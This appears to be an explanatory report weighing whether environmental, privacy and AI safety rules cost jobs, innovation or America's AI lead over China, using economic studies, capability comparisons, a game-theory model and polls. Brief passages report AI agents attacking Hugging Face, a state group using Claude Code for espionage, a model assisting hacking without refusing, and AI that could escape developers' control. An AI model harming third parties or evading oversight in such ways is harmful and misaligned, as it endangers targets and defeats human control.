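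National employment can hold up even if the jobs lost at one foundry do not move to another. Companies hire people to build and run pollution controls, customers buy from other suppliers, and most displaced workers eventually find other jobs. *Jobs Versus the Environment* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2002) studied four heavily polluting industries, including steel and plastics, and found that an extra $1 million of environmental spending came with an average gain of 1.5 jobs, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Over a longer period, total employment depends mostly on the size of the workforce and on spending across the economy. In a recession, though, displaced workers may wait a long time for new jobs.

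Employment totals can also miss what happens to people who lose their jobs. *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation* (Reed Walker, 2013) followed individual workers after the 1990 changes to the clean air law brought more plants under strict rules. Over the following years, the average worker in a newly regulated industry lost a total of 20 per cent of a year's pay. Nearly all of this loss fell on people who left their employer. If one worker in five had left, for example, each would have lost about a full year's pay. The losses were larger where the local job market was weak.

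Walker put the total at about $5.4 billion, which was small compared with estimates of the law's health benefits. But the people who breathe cleaner air do not automatically compensate the foundry worker who has to start again at a lower wage. His finding supports one premise of the jobs argument, that displaced workers will not soon find comparable work. The government could respond by giving companies more time or compensating the workers, so the finding does not show that it should drop the rule.

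### The Porter hypothesis

In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Michael Porter of Harvard Business School and Claas van der Linde argued that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. They reasoned that pollution is often a sign of waste, such as material a factory has paid for and thrown away, and that busy managers overlook ways to reduce this waste until a rule makes them look for them. The resulting savings may cover the cost of complying, especially if the rule sets a goal and lets companies choose how to meet it. Their evidence included a study of 29 chemical plants, in which only one of 181 waste-prevention projects had raised costs overall.

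Other economists replied that companies in competitive markets seldom overlook easy profits for long, and that Porter and van der Linde had picked favourable cases. Companies are also more likely to carry out projects that save money, so 181 completed projects are weak evidence of what a compulsory one would cost.

In 1978 OSHA limited cotton dust, which caused a crippling lung disease in about 20 per cent of textile workers. It expected the limit to cost the industry $280 million a year, assuming that mills would add ventilation and enclose their old machines. Many instead bought modern machines that made less dust, ran faster and needed fewer workers, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the actual cost was about $83 million a year. The share of workers with the disease fell to about 1 per cent. But foreign competition was already pushing the mills to modernise, so the rule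 explains only part of the improvement in efficiency. The modernised mills also employed fewer people, so the jobs argument against a rule can be partly true even when the rule helps an industry to compete.

Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the wider evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They concluded that a country that tightens environmental rules before others do loses some trade, employment and productivity in the short run, mostly in a small group of industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses are small compared with the effects of wages, transport, closeness to customers and other influences on where companies produce. The rules do lead companies to invent cleaner technology, but the savings from it do not usually cover the companies' costs of complying.

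A small average effect can still add up to a large sum. Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) estimated in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* that strict clean air rules reduced the productivity of polluting plants by 4.8 per cent, costing manufacturers about $21 billion a year, or 8.8 per cent of their profits. The estimate excludes health benefits, so it does not show that the rules were a mistake. But it is hard to reconcile with any claim that environmental rules generally pay for themselves.

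### Europe's data protection law

The best evidence that a rule can suppress innovation comes from software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data. It also gives people rights to see and delete the data an organisation holds about them. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Critics had warned that small developers would struggle to comply.

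Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They found that the GDPR led about a third of existing apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the months after it took effect. The fall in new apps worried them more, because nobody can predict which new app will become popular, and the missing ones probably include some that millions of people would have used. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the value users get from apps by about a third.

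This estimate is less certain than the counts of apps, because it depends on the model's assumptions about apps that nobody made. The timing of the fall fits the law well, but developers anywhere can sell to Europeans, so the researchers had no large group of unaffected apps to compare. Their measure of value also leaves out privacy, although the law was partly meant to get rid of apps that made money by selling people's locations without their knowledge.

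Other studies support this. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* that the number of investment deals with young European technology companies fell relative to American ones after the law took effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) report that websites reduced their use of outside companies for services such as advertising and measuring traffic by about 15 per cent soon after the law took effect. Google lost less business than its smaller rivals, so the market became more concentrated. By the end of 2018, however, websites were using as many outside companies as before.

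These findings support the warning that the GDPR would discourage newcomers. They give less support to the competitiveness argument because the GDPR, like the AI Act, also binds foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Google's advantage came from its size, which made the fixed cost of complying easier to bear. An exemption for small companies would reduce this problem but would leave people unprotected when a small company collects sensitive data.

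Other rules besides the GDPR have cost more than their supporters expected. When the EPA wrote rules in 2010 that required more renewable fuel, it assumed that companies would soon make large amounts of cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste. That never happened, and companies had to use other fuels, including ethanol imported from sugarcane-growing countries. Fraas and colleagues conclude that the EPA probably underestimated the cost. Regulators can't count on new technology to make a rule cheaper than expected, as it did with the vinyl chloride limit.

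### How should an official read a forecast of losses?

An official who receives a forecast like the one for vinyl chloride should first find out what it assumes. If it assumes that a whole industry closes, the official needs separate evidence that the rule would close it. If companies already come close to the proposed limit, as Goodrich did in 1974, that is good evidence that the rule would not close the industry. The official should also ask what a slightly weaker rule would cost, because the last step towards a strict limit can cost far more than all the earlier ones.

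An industry's forecast also deserves more suspicion than a regulator's, particularly when it is the top of a range, as the computer companies' $60 billion forecast about encryption was. Suspicion alone doesn't give an official a better figure, so it is safer to check whether the decision would still be right if the forecast were far off. If a rule's expected benefits are $500 million and the industry predicts a cost of $400 million, the rule is worth having even if the industry is right. If the benefits are $200 million, the rule is worth having only if the forecast is more than double the true cost. Industry forecasts have often been that far off, but the official would need evidence about this one, such as a cheaper method that some company already uses.

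The official needs to know how many people would lose their current job, how many of them would find similar work nearby, and how long it would take. The first number alone overstates the loss to the country, but some workers can lose a year's pay even if national employment does not change. To judge the effect on innovation, the official could also ask about companies that do not exist yet, since established companies may do well under a rule that keeps newcomers out.

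This evidence is a weak guide to the effects of rules for frontier AI. Researchers have mostly studied rules they could get data on, and a large share of the studies cover power plants that report their fuel and emissions to the government. OSHA knew in 1974 that 37 plants made PVC, what they produced and roughly how many people worked in them, but nobody can describe next year's AI models or their market well enough to say what would have happened without a rule. Frontier AI also has too few developers for a study like the one of 4.1 million apps.

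It is easier to estimate an upper limit for the direct cost of such rules than for the indirect cost. If a developer with revenue of about $500 million a year, just enough to face the main duties in California's SB 53, hired 20 people to comply at $500,000 each a year, it would spend $10 million a year, or about 2 per cent of its revenue. Such figures are still guesses. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, published by AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". Its author tried asking three chatbots to estimate the hours of work instead.

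Delay could cause larger losses. If a safety test holds back a model for two months, the developer may lose customers, and users go without the model's benefits during that time. But if the test finds a dangerous fault, the delay may prevent a disaster. Past rules give some reason to expect that companies will find faster ways to test once they have to. They are less useful for estimating how much harm the tests would prevent, because the most feared harms from frontier AI have not yet happened. When OSHA set its limit on vinyl chloride, 13 workers had already died.

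## Would safety rules cost a country its lead in AI?

A single short safety review would probably reduce the United States' lead over China only slightly, and might not reduce it at all if developers kept working on their next model during the review. A rule that slowed all development would shrink the lead more the longer it lasted. The best American models were four to nine months ahead in 2026, by most estimates that measure the lead in months. Being first can make a country safer, but only if it uses the time to prepare. Specialists disagree about whether China is racing for the same goal.

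Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that anyone who wants to give up safety rules to win the AI race has to assume three things:

1. A burst of speed without rules produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. Rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
3. Being first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly supervised development takes away.

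Abiri thinks all three are wrong. Most of his figures date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

### How far ahead is the United States?

*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation. Government tests from about that time support his estimate. In the spring CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since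 2023, and never by less than four.

Comparisons of test scores often make the gap look much smaller. It was 2.7 per cent in Stanford University's AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June. But in early December the best American model scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47, or 28 per cent less.

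Much of that difference comes from the choice of tests. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?"), Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) explains that Artificial Analysis adopted harder tests in late October, including real software engineering and scientific research. A Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot had ranked fourth in the world on the old tests but fell sharply on the new ones. Qi, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure the long, difficult work that people now want AI to do.

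Easy tests hide the gap between models, because a test can no longer show which model is best when every good one scores above 90 per cent. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview answered 92.9 per cent. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 per cent.

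The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the leading American models at designing the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

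### Does a lead last?

By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, but Chinese developers have usually matched each one within a year. A country can therefore stay ahead for years even if its rivals soon match each advance.

Abiri emphasises how quickly rivals catch up. On one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. Rivals learn from published research and from employees who change jobs. They can also download open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter because the developers publish the models' inner numbers. Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026.

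The argument that a lead can last depends mainly on computing power. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but the gap in spending between American and Chinese companies is real. Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about twelve times what Alibaba budgeted for three years.

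Qi suggests two newer reasons why the gap may have widened in late 2026. American companies are trying to stop distillation, in which rivals train models on the outputs of better ones. AI also increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so the company with the best model may improve fastest. If so, China's record of catching up is a poor guide to whether it will do so again. But Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese researchers have also made advances of their own. Blocking distillation would therefore slow China's progress but not stop it.

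### How much do safety reviews slow developers?

Nobody has measured how much a safety law slows the most advanced AI companies. The paperwork is probably cheap for companies of that size, so any delay matters more than the cost.

The closest comparison is China, where regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a compulsory security assessment, according to research that Abiri cites. The delay was as long as the low end of Sacks's estimate of the American lead. After regulators standardised the documents, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. A new review may therefore be slowest in its first year, while officials are still working out how to do it.

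American drug reviews also became faster, with the median for a new drug falling from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months under the rules in force from 2012 to 2022. Abiri takes this as evidence that fixed deadlines and enough staff can speed up a review. But 9.9 months is longer than the American lead in AI, so a review that slow could erase that lead if developers had to stop work while they waited.

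Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. He cites a scheme in which Britain's financial regulator let firms try new products under supervision, which cut their approval time by 40 per cent. But that is measured against the regulator's usual process, and a firm that needed no approval would have been faster still. To show that investors welcome clear AI rules, he cites a survey about "digital assets", a term that usually means cryptocurrency. He also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing a law passed after the 2008 financial crisis that added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

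### What would a delay do to the lead?

If a review stops all American development for a month while China continues at its usual pace, the American lead shrinks by one month. If a rule instead slows American development by a share *s* for *T* months, the lead shrinks by *s* × *T* months. A 5 per cent slowdown over two years therefore shrinks the lead by 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months. The table compares these losses with Sacks's six to nine months, counting 30 days as a month.

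| Rule | Time lost | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-day review, all work stops | 1 month | 17% | 11% |
| One 90-day review, all work stops | 3 months | 50% | 33% |
| All development 5% slower for two years | 1.2 months | 20% | 13% |
| Either review, development continues | None | 0% | 0% |

Over two years, the slowdown reduces the lead slightly more than the 30-day review does and much less than the 90-day one. But a single review stops reducing the lead when it ends, while a permanent slowdown continues to. At 5 per cent, the slowdown would match the effect of the 90-day review after five years and eliminate a six-month lead after ten.

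Repeated reviews work like a slowdown. If American developers released two new generations of models a year and stopped all work for 30 days each time, they would lose two months a year, and a six-month lead would be gone in three years. An official should therefore ask how often reviews would happen as well as how long each would last.

The official should also ask what work a safety review would stop. If inspectors can test a finished model while the company's researchers train the next one, the review delays the product but not the research. It doesn't delay the product either if the company would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway. A review sets the company back more if it bars the company from using the new model in its own laboratory, because its researchers lose the model's help.

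These calculations probably overstate the loss in one respect, because they assume that China's pace does not depend on America's. A rival that learns by copying American models would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. The calculations may understate the loss in another respect, because a month's lead will be worth more in 2028 than it was in 2026 if AI keeps speeding up AI research.

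In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. If all American work had stopped, six weeks would have been 16 to 23 per cent of the lead Sacks described. But in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

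That estimate comes from a model and concerns the arrival of dangerous AI, not the gap with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group has proposed holding off superintelligence until 2040, so it has a reason to stress how little six weeks achieves. Still, a pause in one activity at one company should delay the whole field by much less time than the pause lasts. The same reasoning suggests that such a pause does little for safety unless the company uses the time to improve its protections.

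### Does being first make a country safer?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China's aims conflict with America's and that moving as fast as possible is "the only plausible way" to stay militarily ahead. AI does have military value. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes a test in which 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven system chose targets as quickly and efficiently as 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But that gain came from putting AI to use in an army, which a country can fail to do even if it has the best model for six months.

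Mythos Preview is a better example of what a short lead can do. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave selected organisations access first so they could repair their software. If a hostile government had built such a model first, it could have used the flaws to attack. But the lead helped because Anthropic held the model back. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers would have got it at the same time as defenders.

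A leading country's models can also help its rivals directly. Dodge and Hochberg report that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, and broke into about four of them. America's lead in AI did not protect those targets, because the group was using an American product.

American rules also cannot keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released models had done before. It did not refuse to help with hacking in the tests, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights within days, which would let users remove any safeguards it had. People who want fewer rules can fairly say that American restraint will not stop a Chinese company from releasing such a model, but racing will not stop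 it either. The months before such a release are useful mainly for repairing software and preparing other defences.

The gravest danger comes from systems that their developers cannot control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a country that races may lose anyway, frighten its rival into war, or build something that no one can control. Some failures would hurt the leading country first. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from the agents of an American company, OpenAI, rather than from a foreign enemy.

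The third premise therefore depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that skipping a safety review raises a country's chance of staying ahead by two percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by one. Skipping the review makes sense only if falling behind would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects Chinese domination and doubts that AI could escape control will favor skipping a review that someone with the opposite fears would insist on.

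### Is China racing for the same goal?

How bad it would be to fall behind depends partly on what China is trying to build. Many American officials and executives think the country is racing towards AGI or superintelligence to gain a permanent advantage. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this a "dangerous fiction". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

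China's published plans suggest that building AGI is not the government's goal. The country's most detailed AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Chan agrees that AGI is not the government's goal. He thinks Chinese developers are competing mainly to make AI cheaper, get more people to use it and build it into machines such as robots.

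Späth disagrees, writing that for the United States and China the contest is "genuinely first-past-the-post". His claim is about what the two countries stand to gain, and isn't direct evidence of what Chinese leaders intend. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China wants AI to help it reshape the world order, and that it supports international limits because it is behind and expects to cheat.

The leaders of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Chan also describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", and China could later use those chips in a race for superintelligence. A government can keep its most important plans secret, so its published strategies are not conclusive.

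The evidence best fits the view that China wants to be strong in AI but has not made it an overriding goal to reach superintelligence first. This weakens the claim that a short delay would be fatal, because China does not seem to be in an all-out race for something only one country can win. A delay would still carry risks, because Chinese companies could reach AGI without a government plan, and the government could change its mind. American behaviour may influence whether it does, which is why Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that talk of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

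### Why might both countries skip safety?

Two governments can both prefer a safe outcome and still fail to reach it. In the table, the United States and China must each decide whether to keep strict safety rules. The first number in each box is the result's value to the United States and the second is its value to China, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The numbers are only illustrative.

| | China keeps safety rules | China skips them |
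|---|---|---|
| United States keeps safety rules | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States skips them | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China keeps its rules, the United States gets 4 by skipping its own and 3 by keeping them. If China skips its rules, the United States gets 2 by skipping its own and 1 by keeping them. The United States does better by skipping in both cases, and so does China. Both therefore skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept their rules. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

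The result changes if unsafe AI is dangerous enough to the country that builds it. Suppose being the only one to skip the rules is worth 2.5 instead of 4, because the country that gets ahead might lose control of its own system. Each country would then keep its rules if it were confident the other would too, but would still skip them if it expected the other to skip. The obstacle would be mistrust rather than the temptation to cheat. Better evidence about the danger could therefore make an agreement easier, even before anyone has worked out how to punish cheating.

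With the original numbers, an agreement needs both inspections and a penalty. Suppose that a country caught cheating loses 2 points, perhaps because the other side cuts off trade, and that inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*. Cheating is then worth 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 3 points from complying whenever *q* is above one half. Inspectors could miss four cases in ten and still make cheating a losing choice. A smaller penalty would require better inspectors, and with a penalty below 1, even perfect inspections would not deter cheating.

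Dodge and Hochberg think that inspections of AI are almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. This is a strong objection to banning particular uses, but a weaker one to limiting the largest training runs, which need big data centres full of specialised chips. They also want the United States to control chips and rented computing power strictly enough to deny them to China, though they admit that current enforcement has gaps. A government that could enforce such controls would also be better able to detect a secret training run.

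Some proposals try to address the problem of trust. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a pause, discussed by Anthropic, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time, provided this could be effectively verified. It notes that the United States and China would both have to take part. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. That preparation would not slow developers in either country, so governments could begin it before deciding whether they want a limit.

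## Do these arguments change what the public wants?

Growth and security arguments persuade some people, but they do not seem to have turned the American public against safety rules for AI. When pollsters make Americans choose, more pick safety rules than faster development or a lead over China, even though most also want their country to lead in AI. Officials appear more receptive to these arguments than voters, but there is less evidence about officials.

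### How competing arguments affect opinion

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group a different argument about the same policy, and ask everyone whether they support it. Early experiments mostly gave each person only one argument. Chong and Druckman point out in *Counter-Framing Effects* that in politics people usually hear from both sides, and each side has to answer the other.

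The two political scientists had earlier asked people about a plan to limit the growth of a city. Some participants read that the plan would protect open land, some read that it would make housing more expensive, and some read both. Each argument shifted opinion on its own, but the effects largely cancelled out when people read both.

A simple model explains why. Suppose a voter thinks a safety rule is worth +3 for the harm it prevents and −2 for what it costs. If she gives both equal weight, her overall view is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5, and she supports the rule. A speech about costs might raise the weight she gives them to 0.7 without changing how large she thinks they are. Her overall view is then 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5, and she opposes the rule. If she also hears a speech about the harm, the weights move back towards equality.

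The strength of an argument mattered more than how often participants read it. A strong argument beat a weak one even when participants read the weak one repeatedly, and a weak argument could backfire when they compared it with a strong one.

How much the order of arguments matters depends on the audience. When weeks pass between two arguments, the effect of the first fades and most people lean towards the one they heard last. But Chong and Druckman found that people motivated to form a strong opinion at the start tend to defend it against later opposing arguments. A warning about China should therefore have the most effect on people who have not thought much about AI and who hear the warning just before they decide.

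Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* combines the results of 138 framing experiments. On average, frames had a moderate effect on political attitudes and almost none on behaviour, and the effect on attitudes was small when people heard competing frames. Most people who follow the debate on AI have heard about AI's dangers as well as about China, so an experiment that presents a single argument probably exaggerates that argument's effect in public life.

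### Tests of the China argument

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes an early experiment on the rivalry argument. All the participants read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. The researchers then gave some of them one of three short news articles:

- a nationalist article, quoting a senior National Security Council official, which said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
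- a warning, quoting Elon Musk, that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- a similar warning, quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, which appealed to the good of all humanity.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

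The nationalist article did little to change either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, according to the researchers, but Hawking's had no clear effect. This is weak evidence that warnings change opinion more than nationalist arguments do. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent cut-off, chance alone would produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent (1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26). The nationalist article may also have added little because all the participants had just read about a race with China. The experiment was about military spending, so it did not test whether fear of China turns people against safety rules.

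A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, came closer to testing that. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limited rapid AI development or allowed it, then raised the threat of the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI and asked again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer limits on AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Prefer rapid development | 19% | 33% |

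After respondents heard the argument about China, the lead of limits over rapid development fell from 47 percentage points to 17. This large drop shows that the argument can persuade some people. But the poll reported no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some people may have changed their answers because they took the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. Respondents also answered moments after hearing the argument, and they heard no reply from the other side. Half still wanted limits, even though these conditions favoured the argument.

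Framing the issue around safety can also change opinion. In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely than others to want safety put before innovation and to support a complete halt to AI development. Among people who did not read about these uses, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported a halt.

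### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
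- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

People chose proposals for safety about 56 per cent of the time and proposals for innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for who should write the rules and at what level. It understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so people could not choose between purposes. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety about 60 per cent of the time.

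Before choosing, participants read short, balanced accounts of what AI could do at work, in policing and in war. The benefits described included economic growth and an advantage on the battlefield, so participants saw mild versions of the growth and security arguments alongside the case for safety. The preference for safety was about equally strong in all three fields. However, participants did not read that safety rules would eliminate jobs or help a rival, and a stronger argument might have changed more choices.

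The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weakest in China and India. If people in China had no preference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one found there about 7 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. Yet Chinese participants agreed more strongly than those in the other countries that AI needs regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of development.

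That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The Indian sample included few people with little education, so the researchers counted some of them about 17 times as heavily as the average participant, which made the result less precise. Americans also clearly preferred safety, so leading the AI race is not enough to make a public prefer innovation.

The researchers also compared people who had high incomes, a good education and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This elite group preferred safety less strongly but was more supportive of rules written by governments. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, so the result is more likely to be due to chance, and people in this group may not be much like lawmakers.

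### The polls side by side

Polls on AI and China seem to contradict each other, partly because their questions differ. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a race the country must win, and answered "a resounding yes". Six months earlier, a polling firm had found that a majority supported stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that the same firm got a similar result about China in April 2026.

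A poll's sponsor matters as well. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens. The AI Policy Institute, which shared its 2024 poll with TIME, campaigns for slower development. By contrast, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a joint poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. The table also includes Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

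| Poll | People asked | Question or choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | "taking a careful controlled approach", or "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care |
| RAND, March–April 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it "that the United States be the world leader in AI development and use"? | 72% gave at least 6 out of 10 |
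| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep safety and data security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or put speed first | 80% chose rules, 9% speed |
| Human Artistry Campaign, published March 2026 | Americans | Support for AI guardrails, and importance of leading China in technology | Guardrails were more popular |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if that might give China the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |
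| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be "the world's leader" in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Some of the poll wording favours caution. Few people will say they oppose being "careful", and the AI Policy Institute gave them a security reason to choose the careful approach by describing it as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign enemies. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, which may have made the alternative sound like removing existing protections. It did not ask which rules respondents had in mind.

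Public support for leadership depends on which answers are counted as support. Pew Research Center found that 43 per cent called leadership extremely or very important, and 77 per cent called it at least somewhat important. The second figure is close to the 79 per cent in Gallup's poll who said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

Still, the preference for rules over speed is hard to explain by wording alone. It appears in polls with different sponsors and questions, including one whose sponsor wants the country to compete harder. It also crosses party lines. In Gallup's poll, 79 per cent of Republicans chose to keep the rules, and Swartz reports that more Republicans favoured stricter rules than opposed them, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China.

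### Wanting both a lead and strict rules

Most of these results are compatible because many people want both safety rules and a lead. In Gallup's poll, 80 per cent of Americans chose safety rules over speed and 79 per cent thought it important to be ahead, so at least 59 per cent must have given both answers (80 + 79 − 100).

RAND's survey shows the same pattern. In it, 72 per cent of respondents rated American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, but the question did not ask what they would give up for it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) later reported other answers from the survey, including that 78 per cent rated safety monitoring of the most capable AI at 6 or more.

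Participants in the 2019 experiment also did not treat rivalry and cooperation as opposites. Their answers on military investment and on cooperation with China were almost unrelated (correlation of −0.05), and 29 per cent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment.

Polls that ask about each goal separately measure whether people value it at all, while polls that force a choice measure which goal they value more. Someone who rates leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9 will appear to support the technology race in the first kind of poll and regulation in the second, even though her views are the same.

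People's answers to a forced choice also depend on how likely they think the loss is. When pollsters write that a rule will "potentially" give China the lead, respondents decide for themselves how likely that is, and those who doubt the warning can choose the rule without believing they are giving anything up. The polls therefore do not show that a majority would knowingly let China take the lead.

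Many Americans also misjudge which country is ahead in AI. In June 2026 only 12 per cent told Pew Research Center that the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 per cent said China was and 33 per cent were not sure. American models are months ahead of Chinese ones on most tests. Better information could weaken the fear of losing to China, or strengthen the argument against regulation by showing people that the United States has a lead to protect.

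Fear of China may have more effect on whom people trust to control AI than on whether they want it controlled. Sargent and colleagues found that people who worried more about Chinese leadership were more likely to want the US government or private firms to manage advanced AI, while people who thought monitoring more important were more likely to prefer a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above", which suggests that many people had no firm view about who should be in charge.

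### Do the arguments work on the public or on officials?

Polls mostly do not show majorities turning against rules when the question mentions China. Yet politicians have cited growth or rivalry when vetoing, delaying and weakening AI rules, which suggests that the arguments influence officials more than voters. Officials also have reasons to accept them that most voters lack, such as responsibility for investment and national defence.

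Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Marc Andreessen has similarly described policymakers changing their position when he mentioned China. Their agreement is more convincing because they have very different views of the race, but both were describing impressions.

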